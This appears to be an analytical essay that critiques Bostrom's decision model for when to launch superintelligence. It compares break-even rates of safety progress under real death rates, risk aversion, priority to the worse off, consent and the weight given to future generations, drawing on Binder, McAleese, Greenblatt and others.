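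Setting the derivative of expected utility to zero reproduces both waits. The same calculation gives a best wait of 11 minutes at a risk of 5% and about one second at 1%, both rounded to an immediate launch in the table. At a risk of 50%, the best wait is 20 months even if research makes no progress, but the table lists an immediate launch, presumably because Bostrom compared only launching now with never launching in that row.

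Bostrom also tries an exponential utility function, which gives the first moments of life only a finite value. This removes the waits of a few days and two longer ones. From a starting risk of 50%, the power function gives a wait of 1.9 years with progress of 0.1% a year and 4.4 years with 1%. The 1.9-year wait in particular has almost nothing to do with safety. With the exponential function, the best choice in both cases is to launch now.

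The problem comes from counting life only from the present, so that someone who dies today at 60 has a total of zero. Health economists usually count this way too, and it makes little difference when they compare eight more years with ten. It matters much more when one possible outcome is that everybody dies at once.

### Would people take the gamble?

Bostrom reports the launch risk at the best launch date for each combination of starting risk and rate of progress. It ranges from 0.6%, when research removes 99% of the remaining risk each year, to 70.8%, when research removes 0.1% a year and the starting risk is 80% or higher. If research removes 10% a year and the starting risk is at least 50%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 21%. Without risk aversion, it would be 25%.

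The launches at 70.8% come only after waits of 122 years or more. People alive then who repeated the calculation for themselves would refuse, because they would prefer an immediate launch to no launch only if the risk were below 61%. Some of the earlier launches are hardly cautious either, even though this version of the model is supposed to represent aversion to risk. From a starting risk of 50% with progress of 1% a year, the best plan is to launch after 4.4 years, with a 47.9% risk to everyone's life.

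Bostrom's example shows how mild this aversion is. Someone with a curvature of 0.26 would turn down a coin flip between doubling their future years and immediate death, but would accept the bet if the chance of death were just under 40%. Even with Bostrom's highest curvature, 0.35, they would accept it at just over 36%. I doubt many people would. Bostrom concludes that "even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the overall picture", but he has tested only mild aversion.

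Suppose instead that somebody would accept at most a 5% chance of immediate death in return for doubling their future years. In this function, that preference corresponds to a curvature of about 0.93. In the setting of Bostrom's table, the highest risk at which they would prefer launching now to never launching falls from 61% to about 9%. At a launch risk of 20%, they would want to wait even if safety research made no progress.

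Curvature cannot go much higher. At 1 or above, the function makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no reward could justify even a one-in-a-million chance of it. (The curvatures of 2 or more that Jones considers apply to consumption, not to length of life.)

Häggström thinks ordinary people are far more cautious than Bostrom's model implies. If asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects most people would not name 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would instead think the question was crazy. He is guessing, without survey data, and people's answers to such a strange question might not be stable. But he also objects to overruling those answers because people are supposedly confused about what they want, which he regards as paternalism.

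Higher curvature may also be the wrong way to represent this caution. *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013) studied choices between gambles over length of life and found that people avoided risk even though their utility for gained years was almost linear. For gains, the study could explain this by pessimism about probabilities, meaning that people gave the good outcome less weight than its stated probability justified. It also found loss aversion, with lost years weighing more heavily than the same number of gained years.

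Bostrom's formula includes neither pessimism nor loss aversion. A planner might reasonably leave out the pessimism, since it looks like a mistake about probabilities. Loss aversion is harder to dismiss, because a failed launch would take away decades that people already expect to live, while a successful one would add centuries that hardly anyone expects.

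## Real death rates, age and priority to the worse off

How much people lose by waiting also depends on the annual death rate, which is easier to measure than their attitudes to risk. In the basic model, 250 of every 10,000 people die during each year of waiting, but the real number is about 76.

### How many people die in a year

Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give a similar total of 63 million for 2025. *All countries*, a table that the French demographic institute INED takes from United Nations projections, gives a similar rate of 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people for 2026. At the model's rate of 2.5%, more than 200 million people would die this year.

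For a short wait, the current death rate is the one that matters. The break-even rate is m0(1 − P) − m1, where m0 stands for the share of people who die during the wait. How long everyone else would have lived without superintelligence makes no difference, because they will still be alive at the launch. At a launch risk of 20%, the real death rate gives

0.0076 × 0.8 − 0.0007 = 0.0054

or 0.54 points a year, compared with 1.93 in the basic model. As a proportion, the risk has to fall by 2.7% a year instead of 9%.

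| Launch risk now | Break-even rate if 2.5% die each year | Break-even rate if 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.40 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 2.30 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 1.93 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.03 |

The same correction lowers the break-even rate in the versions with discounting, by 1.39 points in every setting when the launch risk is 20%. With 3% discounting and life no better after the launch, the rate drops from 1.33 to −0.06, so a short wait is worthwhile even if research does not reduce the risk. If life becomes twice as good, the rate drops from 2.86 to 1.47, and if ten times as good, from 4.09 to 2.70. Someone who discounts heavily and expects a much better life therefore still needs fast safety progress to justify waiting, because most of their loss from delay comes from discounting, which the death rate does not affect.

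### Why the model's deaths come too early

The 2.5% is based on an average of 40 remaining years of life, which is roughly right but probably a little low. Bostrom subtracts the median age from life expectancy at birth, but people of median age have already survived childhood, so they can expect to live longer than that. GeoRank, a statistics site that uses United Nations life tables, gives 48 more years for what appears to be a 30-year-old. Using 48 years in the model would lower the break-even rate at a 20% risk only to 1.6 points.

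The larger error comes from assuming a constant hazard. Under that assumption, a newborn and a 90-year-old are equally likely to die this year, and 8% of today's population is still alive a century from now. Those very long lives raise the average, so many other people must die early to keep average remaining life at 40 years. Real deaths cluster in old age, so fewer of them fall in the first years of a wait than the constant hazard implies.

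Population projections imply that more than three-quarters of the people alive in 2025 would live through a 25-year wait, compared with only 54% in the model. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) lists 3.25 billion people under 25 in 2050, and the United Nations expects a total population of 9.6 billion that year. The other 6.4 billion or so were already alive in 2025.

The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Statistics Times (2025), using the same projections, lists 92 million deaths for 2050. Even if all of those were among the 6.4 billion, their death rate would be only 1.4%, and the break-even rate at a 20% risk would be about 1.1 points. A rough extension of the calculation, using projected births, suggests that the rate for people now alive will pass 2.5% in the early 2070s. Until then the model overstates the yearly cost of waiting, and afterwards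 it understates it. (A war or a medical breakthrough near the launch would change the rate again.)

Using the deaths in the United Nations projections delays the best launch date by years. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to about nine years, and the risk at launch drops from 18.6% to below 8%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best wait grows from 9.4 years to 16 or 17, and the risk at launch drops from 18.6% to about 9%.

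Using real death rates also changes the result for very high risks. If the launch risk is stuck at 95%, the basic model favours an immediate launch, because 70 expected years are better than 40. With real death rates, waiting is better for now, because so few people die each year. A year of waiting gives the survivors another year of ordinary life, and those who die lose only a 5% chance of a long one. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the yearly death rate reaches 1.4%, which for people now alive happens around the middle of the century. Measured by expected years of life, launching at a 95% risk is still better than never launching.

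### Thresholds for the old and the young

A population average hides large differences between people. The simplest model of these differences gives each person a constant hazard of death equal to one divided by their remaining years. If the launch risk is 20%, it must then fall by 7.9 percentage points a year for waiting to break even for someone with 10 years left, and by 1.3 points a year for someone with 60 years left.

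These figures repeat the model's mistake on a smaller scale, since a teenager with 60 years left does not face a one-in-60 chance of dying this year. In adults, the death rate doubles roughly every eight years. The table below applies that pattern to each person, still assuming a 20% launch risk and 1,400 years of life after a success. The last column shows each person's expected years of life if the launch is ten years from now and the risk falls by 10% a year. Launching now gives each of them an expected 1,120 years.

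| Years left without a launch | Break-even rate, constant hazard | Chance of dying this year, rising hazard | Break-even rate, rising hazard | Expected years if the launch is in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 4.8% | 3.8 | 612 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 1.2% | 0.9 | 1,077 |
| 40 | 1.9 | 0.17% | 0.06 | 1,278 |
| 60 | 1.3 | 0.03% | −0.05 | 1,307 |

Young people have almost no selfish reason to hurry. Healthy people of about 20 in rich countries already have the low death rate that everyone has in the model after a successful launch, so launching this year instead of next would not lower theirs. For them the break-even rate at a 20% risk is slightly negative, so they should prefer to wait a year even if safety research stands still. This holds only while they are young. Without a launch they would eventually age and die, so they still want one at some point.

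A ten-year wait cuts the launch risk from 20% to 7%, but someone with 10 years left to live is more likely than not to die before the launch. The wait costs that person about 500 expected years of life, while someone with 60 years left gains nearly 190.

The population's break-even rate of 0.54 points is therefore an average of rates close to zero for most people and much higher rates for the old and the seriously ill, and it is not typical of either group. According to INED, 10.6% of people are aged 65 or over, so a large majority would expect to gain from the ten-year wait. A minority would lose far more per person than each of the others gained.

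### Priority to the worse off

Bostrom argues that this minority should count for more under prioritarian weighting, which gives a benefit more moral weight the worse off its recipient is. People who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick are also less able to wait for better odds. Giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date earlier.

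He separates priority to the worse off from the diminishing value of extra years. A poor person may benefit more from a hundred dollars than a rich person would, and may also have a stronger claim to it because their life is worse overall. That claim could hold even if both would benefit equally, for instance if the rich person had run out of cash and needed a taxi. Similarly, a prioritarian might favour people with short lives even if an extra year did everyone the same amount of good.

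In the break-even formula, priority weights change only the death rate, which becomes a weighted average. Suppose people over 65 account for 60% of all deaths, which makes their yearly death rate about 4.3% and everyone else's 0.34%. At a 20% risk, counting each person over 65 twice raises the break-even rate from 0.54 to 0.81 points. A planner would have to count each of them about ten times to get back to the basic model's 1.9 points. Giving priority to the worse off therefore supports an earlier launch, but moderate weights make up for only a small part of the reduction that comes from using real death rates.

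The argument from poverty is less straightforward. Bostrom concludes that poorer people still tend to have fewer years left to live than people in rich countries, although their younger populations narrow the gap. But for a short wait the current death rate matters more than the years left, and INED's figures show a lower death rate in Africa than in Europe. Africa has 7.5 deaths per 1,000 people and Europe 11.4, even though life expectancy at birth is 64 years in Africa and 80 in Europe. At a launch risk of 20%, these death rates give break-even rates of 0.53 points for Africa and 0.84 for Europe. Giving extra weight to Africans would therefore, if anything, slightly favour a short wait.

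Poverty favours an earlier launch if superintelligence would improve poor people's lives more than rich people's. Without discounting, this hardly matters, for the same reason that better lives hardly changed the basic model. With 3% discounting it matters a good deal, because the break-even rate rises from 1.47 points for a doubling of quality to 2.70 for a tenfold improvement. The argument also depends on the gains reaching the poor, which Bostrom leaves outside the scope of his paper.

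### Four ways to count a lifespan

A prioritarian has to decide who is worse off before giving them priority. Bostrom considers four ways of treating length of life as an advantage.

Under the first, people are worse off the fewer *years they have left*. This gives old people extra weight, and since they have the most to gain from an early launch, the best launch date is earlier.

The second is based on the *years people have already lived*, so the young count as worse off and the best launch date moves later. Bostrom thinks this is a mistake. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die of a genetic condition at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim just for having lived fewer years. If anything, he thinks the 20-year-old's claim might be stronger.

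Bostrom finds it more plausible to count *total years*, from birth to death. The two patients then have equal claims, since both will die at 30 without treatment. In rich countries, he expects people now around 80 to have the shortest total lifespans, because children can expect decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most children will. Most of the population there is younger than 80, so the measure tends to give the young less weight and favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, high infant mortality gives newborns short expected lifespans as well, and he leaves the overall effect there open.

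Measuring how well off people are by their total years of life would favour an early launch more strongly if a breakthrough in life extension were coming anyway. Suppose people expect one in 30 years without superintelligence. Anyone who would die before then is far worse off than anyone who would still be alive, and so gets correspondingly more weight.

The fourth view, which Bostrom calls the *full cup*, holds that dying before about 70 is bad for a person but that living much beyond 70 adds little. It favours a much later launch, because most of the extra years that superintelligence might bring would have little value, although a better quality of life would still count. The old would have little at stake, while the young would have the most to lose, because a failed launch could stop them from reaching 70. The young would also get priority because they have not reached that age yet.

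As a rough illustration, suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years before turning 70, and that years after 70 count for nothing. Even a launch certain to succeed would add only three years. If quality of life stays the same, launching now beats never launching only when the risk is below 1 − 37/40, or 7.5%, instead of 97%.

Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks it confuses age with the conditions that usually come with it. Extra years at 85 may look unattractive because they often involve illness, loneliness and loss of independence. Superintelligence is supposed to remove those conditions, and a healthy 85-year-old with friends and a future has much the same reasons to go on living as anyone else. He adds that old people value their remaining time highly even now. In *Health Values of Hospitalized Patients 80 Years or Older* (1998), Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues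 asked patients how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. People answering on the patients' behalf underestimated this reluctance, and patients still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

This seems a good answer to the full-cup argument. If a treatment restored youthful health at 70, it is hard to see why the next year of life should be worth less than the one before.

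### Fair innings

The fair-innings view in medical ethics resembles the full cup, but it concerns fairness between people. John Harris defended a version of it in *The Value of Life* (1985), and Alan Williams developed another in 1997. As Bostrom summarises it in a footnote, someone who dies before reaching a normal lifespan has missed out on a fair share of life, so people who would otherwise fall short should have priority for treatment. Someone who holds this view can agree that a healthy year at 85 is worth as much as one at 25, so Bostrom's argument against the full cup does not refute it.

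His example of the two patients does not count against it either. Both would die at 30, so they fall equally short and have equal claims. A failed launch is different because it kills people at their current ages, so a 10-year-old would have lived 10 years and an 80-year-old 80.

Bostrom weights people by how well off they would be without a launch. A prioritarian could instead look at how badly off people end up, and after a failed launch the worst off would be the children. If the planner values each complete life by the logarithm of its length, a standard way of giving more weight to short lives, the difference between dying today and living another 1,400 years is 4.9 units for the 10-year-old and 2.9 for the 80-year-old. Avoiding a failed launch then matters more for the child, so the break-even rate falls instead of rising. The prioritarian case for speed therefore depends on judging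 how well off people are before the launch rather than after it.

Even if fairness to the young favors waiting, many people would die young during the wait. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) estimates that just under 5 million children died before the age of five in 2023. But about 3.3 billion people are under 25, so cutting launch risk by only 0.15 percentage points would save, on average, as many of them as the number of young children who die in a year. During a long wait, a growing share of deaths would also be among people who had already lived long lives. By the late 2050s, the United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at 80 or older, up from 17% in 1995.

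One of Bostrom's replies does apply to fair innings. The idea of a normal lifespan is relative, so if people normally lived to 500, a fair share would presumably be much longer than 70 years. An 80-year-old who died a year before a successful launch would then have missed most of a normal life, as would everyone else who died during the wait. That would be unfair, but it happens only if the launch succeeds, whereas a child killed by a failed launch loses out even by today's standard. At a launch risk of 20%, fair innings seems to favour waiting when the risk is falling faster. At 1%, it is a much weaker objection to the claims of the old.

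### Who dies and who benefits

Another objection is that averages can hide terrible outcomes. The basic model does not distinguish a 20% chance of killing everyone from a launch that is certain to kill 20% of people. That would be about 1.7 billion of the 8.3 billion people now alive, roughly as many as the United Nations expects to die from all causes between now and 2047. A reader of Bostrom's paper argued that the gamble is worse than the certain killing for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the survivors of the killing could rebuild. The reader concluded that if the killing is monstrous, the gamble must be too.

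Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally bad. He added that the two cases differ in equality. Choosing the victims by lottery would give everyone the same chance of surviving but leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and some egalitarians object to unequal results as well as unequal chances.

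The second reply is the stronger one. When everyone faces the same risk for the same possible benefit, nobody is sacrificed for anybody else. The distinction between killing and allowing progress to continue is less convincing when the question is whether to launch, because launching is a deliberate act. But the shared gamble is not equally good for everyone. In the table above, an immediate launch exposes a person with 60 years left to a risk that waiting would have reduced, mainly for the benefit of people who cannot wait. Delay protects the young but harms people who will die before the launch. Averaging life-years settles this conflict by adding the gains and losses together, so people who reject that kind of addition have no reason to accept the resulting launch date.

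### Consent and what people want for their children

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström objects that nobody has asked the people concerned, and argues that a risk of this kind requires their informed consent. He concedes that requiring it from every person on Earth may be too much, since that would amount to a complete ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

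One could reply that people dying now have not consented to delay either. Most people are also young enough to gain from waiting, so a self-interested majority could vote for a long delay and leave the old and sick to die during it. Majority consent and priority for the worse off can therefore lead to different launch dates.

The two sides are still unequal. Medical ethics treats performing a dangerous operation without the patient's permission as far worse than postponing it, even when operating offers better odds. By the same distinction, a launch needs more justification than a delay with the same expected harm. How much more is hard to put into a formula, and a consent rule does not produce a break-even rate.

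Bostrom gives several reasons why votes might not match people's interests. People disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is and how good life would be afterwards, and they may misjudge what is good for them or give the answer that sounds respectable. They may also care about others, so an old person who would benefit from an immediate launch might prefer a later one for the sake of a grandchild.

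He thinks such concerns roughly cancel out, because young people also care about their parents and grandparents, who need an earlier launch. For example, someone with 10 years left has a break-even rate of 3.8 points if they consider only themselves. If they also care half as much about each of four grandchildren with 60 years left as about themselves, their rate drops to 1.2 points. A grandchild who cares half as much about each of two such grandparents moves from about zero to 1.9 points. Bostrom adds that a prioritarian who gives the old more weight would also give more weight to the people the old care about, which favours a slightly later launch.

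These concerns cancel out only if the old and the young care about each other equally. Bostrom assumes this without evidence, and many parents would accept a much larger sacrifice for their children than they would want their children to make for them. If the old care more about the young than the young care about the old, this favours waiting. People also care about grandchildren who have not been born yet, but a calculation limited to people now alive leaves them out.

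## Counting future generations

A view that counts unborn grandchildren has no obvious reason to exclude later generations, and the impersonal view counts them all. The deaths of people now alive are then only a small part of the loss from a failed launch, so the break-even rate falls far below the 0.54 percentage points a year calculated from real death rates at a launch risk of 20%. It stays above zero because something else might destroy humanity during the wait.

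### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom gave the best-known argument of this kind in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, concluding that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Stars are already burning fuel that could support an enormous number of lives, so every year before humanity spreads into space loses people who might have lived. That is a reason for speed, but galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. Such a delay would therefore lose only a tiny share of the future that extinction would eliminate entirely.

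Suppose the future would last a billion years, all equally valuable. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is then worth 1% of those years, or 10 million. A one-year delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by one in a billion, or 0.0000001 percentage points. (At a launch risk of 20%, the break-even rate is a fifth lower, because the delay postpones a future that has only an 80% chance of happening.) The person-affecting rate of 0.54 points per year is more than 5 million times as high.

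By this standard, a century of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the launch risk by one in ten million, even though nearly everyone now alive would die during it. Even if the future lasted only a million years, the break-even rate would be just 0.0001 percentage points a year.

The calculation leaves out everything that could go wrong during the delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes carry an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10 million years. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who was comparing the sizes of two losses rather than proposing a pause of that length, but it does mean that one in a billion is the wrong break-even rate for any real delay.

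### Background existential risk

Binder's 2021 model includes the missing risk. The only aim in the model is to maximise the probability that humanity reaches a "win-state", in which an aligned superintelligence protects it from all later dangers. Until the launch, humanity faces a background existential risk with a hazard rate of h a year. A failed launch means extinction. The probability of reaching the win-state with a launch at time t is therefore the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds:

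W(t) = e^(−h·t) × (1 − P(t))

Differentiating gives

W′(t) = e^(−h·t) × [−P′ − h(1 − P)]

so waiting slightly longer is worthwhile when

−P′ > h(1 − P)

Bostrom describes the same optimum, saying that the wait should end when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Safety" here means the chance of success, 1 − P. If that chance rises from 80% to 80.08% in a year, the proportional improvement is 0.1%, which just offsets a background hazard of 0.1%.

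The table below applies the condition to a launch risk of 20%. The last two columns show results if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Background existential risk (h) | Chance of a background catastrophe within a century | Break-even rate (points a year) | Best wait | Launch risk after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 1% | 0.008 | 51 years | 0.09% |
| 0.1% a year | 10% | 0.08 | 29 years | 0.9% |
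| 1% a year | 63% | 0.8 | 8 years | 8.7% |

Even a small background risk makes the delay justified by the 2003 result much shorter. If the background risk h is 0.1% a year, cutting the launch risk from 20% to 19% is worth a delay of about 12 years instead of 10 million. If h is 1%, it is worth about 15 months. The length of the future no longer matters, because a background catastrophe and a failed launch would both destroy all of it.

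The condition has the same form as the person-affecting one, m0(1 − P) − m1, but h, the existential risk humanity faces while it waits, replaces m0, the rate at which individuals die while they wait. There is no m1 term because Binder assumes that a successful launch ends all other existential risk. If a hazard of h1 remained afterwards, and the aim were to make civilisation last as long as possible, the break-even rate would be h(1 − P) − h1. With h at 0.1%, a launch risk of 20% and a superintelligence that only halved h, the rate would fall from 0.08 to 0.03 percentage points.

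The philosopher David Thorstad also considers the risks that remain later in *High Risk, Low Reward*. As Riley Harris summarises his argument, if existential risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so, and the case for reducing them is stronger when they are lower. This is because surviving one catastrophe gains less time when later risks are high. A civilisation that escapes one but still faces a 0.1% risk every year can expect to last another 1,000 years, far short of a billion. The number of future people is therefore astronomical only if superintelligence, or something else, makes later centuries extremely safe.

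Binder's model also has no equivalent of the 97% limit, above which launching is worse than never launching. If the background risk never goes away, humanity eventually dies out without a launch, so any chance of success is better than none. With h at 0.01%, humanity could expect about 10,000 more years without a launch, but the model gives those years no value and favours launching even if AI risk is stuck at 99%. That is reasonable if success brings a billion years, since a 1% chance of a billion is worth 10 million, but not if the expected future is much shorter.

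An actor that worries mainly about its own survival will accept more risk than humanity should. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, while humanity's background risk is 0.1%. With progress of 10% a year, the government would launch once the launch risk had fallen to 8.7%, but humanity would do best to wait until it reached 0.9%. Binder infers that spreading a safety technique could make the world more dangerous if it lowers the risk enough for such a government to launch but not enough to justify a launch for humanity. This could happen only if the government would otherwise have missed its chance to launch, because in the model ordinary progress would eventually have brought the risk down to 8.7% anyway.

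### Adding up the other dangers

McAleese makes the same comparison without calculus by distinguishing state risk from step risk. State risk, such as the danger of nuclear war, builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Step risk comes from moving to a new level of technology, such as by launching superintelligence, and does not depend on how long the move takes.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research might lower this by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving the problem would take about 50 years. Both guesses are meant only to have the right order of magnitude.

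That may be enough, because Ord's estimates of the state risks are much smaller. He puts nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 per century each, and natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000. Adding natural disasters and other environmental damage brings the total to at most about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the percentage point a year that McAleese expects from research.

McAleese therefore thinks the best argument for speed comes from other steps, particularly synthetic biology and nanotechnology. If those technologies mature before superintelligence, humanity will have to survive them without its help. A constant h represents this danger poorly, because one more year of waiting might not change the order in which the technologies arrive, or it might be the year somebody engineers a much worse pathogen.

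McAleese's rule favours speeding up if each further year of waiting adds more than about 1% of other existential risk. The rule needs a correction for the chance that the launch itself would have destroyed the future. At a launch risk of 50%, the factor 1 − P in Binder's condition halves the expected loss from waiting, so the other risks would have to exceed 2% a year to outweigh a one-point fall in launch risk. McAleese also writes that delay tends to reduce total risk when AI risk is high relative to the others. This holds if a higher risk also falls faster. In either model, there is no reason to wait if launch risk stays at 50%.

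### Rates that people state

On the EA Forum and LessWrong, where much of this argument takes place, people often state a break-even rate without deriving it. Under a common 1% rule, AI development should be slowed only if each year of delay lowers the risk of human extinction by more than one percentage point. This rule is person-affecting. Its threshold is roughly the world's yearly death rate rounded up, and is nearly twice the 0.54 points calculated from real death rates.

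Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, puts his break-even rate at roughly 0.1 points a year, all things considered. If human deaths were the only harm from delay, he would lower it to 0.002 points. He estimates that about 0.7% of people die each year, so the lower rate implies that he considers extinction about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

The gap between Greenblatt's two figures comes from dangers during the wait. He assumes that at least the US government is already taking strong action against misaligned AI. He guesses that each year of delay then carries about a 1% chance of a shock that leaves powerful AI to be developed under worse governance. His 0.1 points is therefore partly a forecast, and it would change with the political situation even if his values stayed the same. It is close to Binder's rate for a background risk of 0.1%, although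 Greenblatt is thinking less about extinction before the launch than about a more dangerous launch.

Another participant in the same debate thought 0.1 points was much too high for a society to accept. This person argued that no government would knowingly take a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI one year sooner, and that 0.01 points would be closer to what societies endorse. Greenblatt agreed that governments wouldn't accept the trade, but pointed out that they tolerate large nuclear risks that they could apparently reduce. He also suspected that status quo bias makes speeding up by a year at the cost of 0.1% extra risk seem much worse than refusing to wait a year to remove the same risk.

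The table below puts these stated figures beside the calculated rates, which assume a launch risk of 20%. The stated figures are given without a launch risk.

| Basis | Break-even rate (points a year) |
|---|---|
| A billion-year future and no background risk | 0.00000008 |
| Greenblatt, if deaths are the only cost | 0.002 |
| Binder's model, h = 0.01% | 0.008 |
| Binder's model, h = 0.1% | 0.08 |
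| Greenblatt, all things considered | 0.1 |
| People now alive, real death rates | 0.54 |
| Binder's model, h = 1% | 0.8 |
| The 1% rule | 1 |
| People now alive, Bostrom's basic model | 1.93 |

### Would the 1% rule cause extinction?

A critic of the 1% rule argued that following it consistently would more likely than not cause humanity's extinction within 100 years, because the rule accepts at least a 1% chance of death each year in exchange for faster AI. The arithmetic would be right if the risk recurred every year, since the chance of surviving 100 years at 1% a year is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

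Launch risk does not come back every year, though. The rule picks a launch date, and once the launch has happened, there are no more years of delay to trade away. How much risk it accepts depends on how research progresses:

- If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the rule waits about seven years and launches at 9.5%.
- If it starts at 50% and falls at the same proportional rate, the rule waits about 16 years and again launches at 9.5%.
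- If it starts at 80% and falls by a steady 0.9 points a year, the rule launches immediately, at 80%.

So the charge is wrong when research is quick, but right when research is slow and steady. The rule is then bad even for people alive today, whose break-even rate at an 80% risk is only 0.08 points.

The charge would also be right if humanity kept facing similar choices and gambled each time. One commenter replied that this probably won't happen, because few technologies other than AI offer people now alive a much longer life in exchange for a risk to humanity's future. Someone who wants to live for 1,000 years also has good reason to stop gambling once that becomes possible. The same commenter favoured slowing down and thought that a delay of about ten years would probably pass even the 1% rule. If so, the choice of rate matters less to current policy than it seems, because governments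 and companies are doing far less than even the 1% rule would require.

### How much weight does the future need?

If the person-affecting view is only one component of a better view, as Bostrom suggested, a planner needs some way to combine the two rates. A simple compromise gives humanity's future beyond the present generation a weight of k, measured in multiples of what a successful launch is worth to everyone now alive. If k is 1, losing all future generations is as bad as losing the long lives of the present one. The break-even rate is then approximately

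[m0(1 − P) − m1] / (1 + k) + h(1 − P)

where m0 covers ordinary deaths only. The first part is the person-affecting rate, divided by 1 + k because each point off the launch risk now protects future generations too. The second part is Binder's rate. Nothing divides it, since a background catastrophe would destroy the present generation and the future together.

With real death rates, a launch risk of 20% and a background risk of 0.1% a year, this gives the following.

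| Weight on future generations (k) | Break-even rate (points a year) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.09 |
| No limit | 0.08 |

Most of the drop comes from giving the future any substantial weight. Two people who agree about the background risk, h, should set fairly similar rates even if one thinks future generations matter ten times as much as the present one and the other thinks they matter a trillion times as much. Whether the future holds 10^15 or 10^23 lives therefore has almost no effect on when to launch, but whether h is 0.01% or 1% changes the rate by a factor of up to 100.

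A planner could also extend the person-affecting view slightly, to count everyone alive on the launch date. Under United Nations projections, about a third of the 9.6 billion people alive in 2050 will have been born since 2025. A failed launch would kill them too, so cutting the launch risk by one point would save 96 million people instead of 64 million. At a 20% risk, the break-even rate in 2050 would be about 0.7 points rather than 1.1. Counting these people hardly affects the case for a short wait, but it weakens the case for ending a long one.

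### Do people value the future this way?

Several people in the discussion under Bostrom's paper doubted that the public gives much weight to possible people. One commenter pointed out that birth rates are falling worldwide, that political debate mostly concerns the living, and that emissions keep rising despite decades of argument about the climate. The same commenter quoted a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

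None of this is strong evidence that people give the future no weight. People may have fewer children because housing is expensive or they want to do other things, and still care whether anyone has children. Schubert and colleagues also found that many more participants judged extinction uniquely bad when asked to suppose that humanity's future would otherwise be very good, which is the case that matters here.

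A critic of the paper replied that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and store nuclear waste for centuries. The critic also expected that nearly any politician, if asked, would call it a catastrophe for everyone to become infertile, even if they otherwise lived out happy lives. On a purely person-affecting calculation, there would be little wrong with that outcome.

Bostrom answered that governments are still closer to benefiting their present citizens than to weighing all possible people equally. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the living, and many leave large debts to their successors. He is probably right, but he compares the two extremes, k at zero and k without limit. The infertility example suggests that most people are somewhere in between, and a modest weight is enough to lower the break-even rate a lot. Even a person-affecting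 view would give the future some weight if it counted the preferences that Kulveit said the life-years calculation leaves out.

Greenblatt guessed that common-sense views imply a break-even rate of about 0.1 points a year, because people seem to care more about children growing up and humanity carrying on than about defeating ageing. An opponent put it nearer to 1 point, citing how much more societies spend on health care than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt replied that they spend even less on research explicitly aimed at ageing. The opponent countered that much ordinary medicine helps old people live longer, which Greenblatt partly conceded. Spending is poor evidence for either figure, since it also depends on what people think money can achieve.

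### Earlier generations

Another objection is that if our ancestors had followed the person-affecting rule, we might never have existed. Under the go/no-go calculation, a generation with 30 years left to live should accept any gamble that offers 1,400 years and has more than about a 2% chance of success. Suppose each of ten successive generations could have gambled on immortality with a 90% risk of extinction. The first would have accepted, and there would be a 90% chance that nobody was alive today.

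A defender can say that no earlier generation had such an offer. Alchemists had nothing like a 2% chance of defeating death, so under the rule they should not have bet humanity on it. A bolder reply is that if an earlier generation had gambled and lost, the people who were never born as a result would not have been wronged, because they would never have existed. The first reply is true only by luck, since under the rule any generation that could take the gamble should still have taken it. The two views mainly disagree about whether the second reply is acceptable, and the calculation can't settle that.

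Under the compromise formula, it takes little to avoid the conclusion. If humanity's future would be just as good without the gamble, the highest risk that the ancestors should accept falls from 98% to 49% when k is 1, and to 9% when k is 10.

One critic compared Bostrom's approach to advising somebody who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others, which is unfair to person-affecting views in general. As another commenter replied, some people who give much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold such views, because they don't think altruism requires creating new happy people while existing people suffer. Bostrom argued that working out what a serious theory implies is normal in philosophy, and that his earlier impersonal papers were even further from how governments make decisions. The critic was more persuasive in pointing out that the sentence comparing superintelligence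 to surgery has no condition such as "if only people now alive count".

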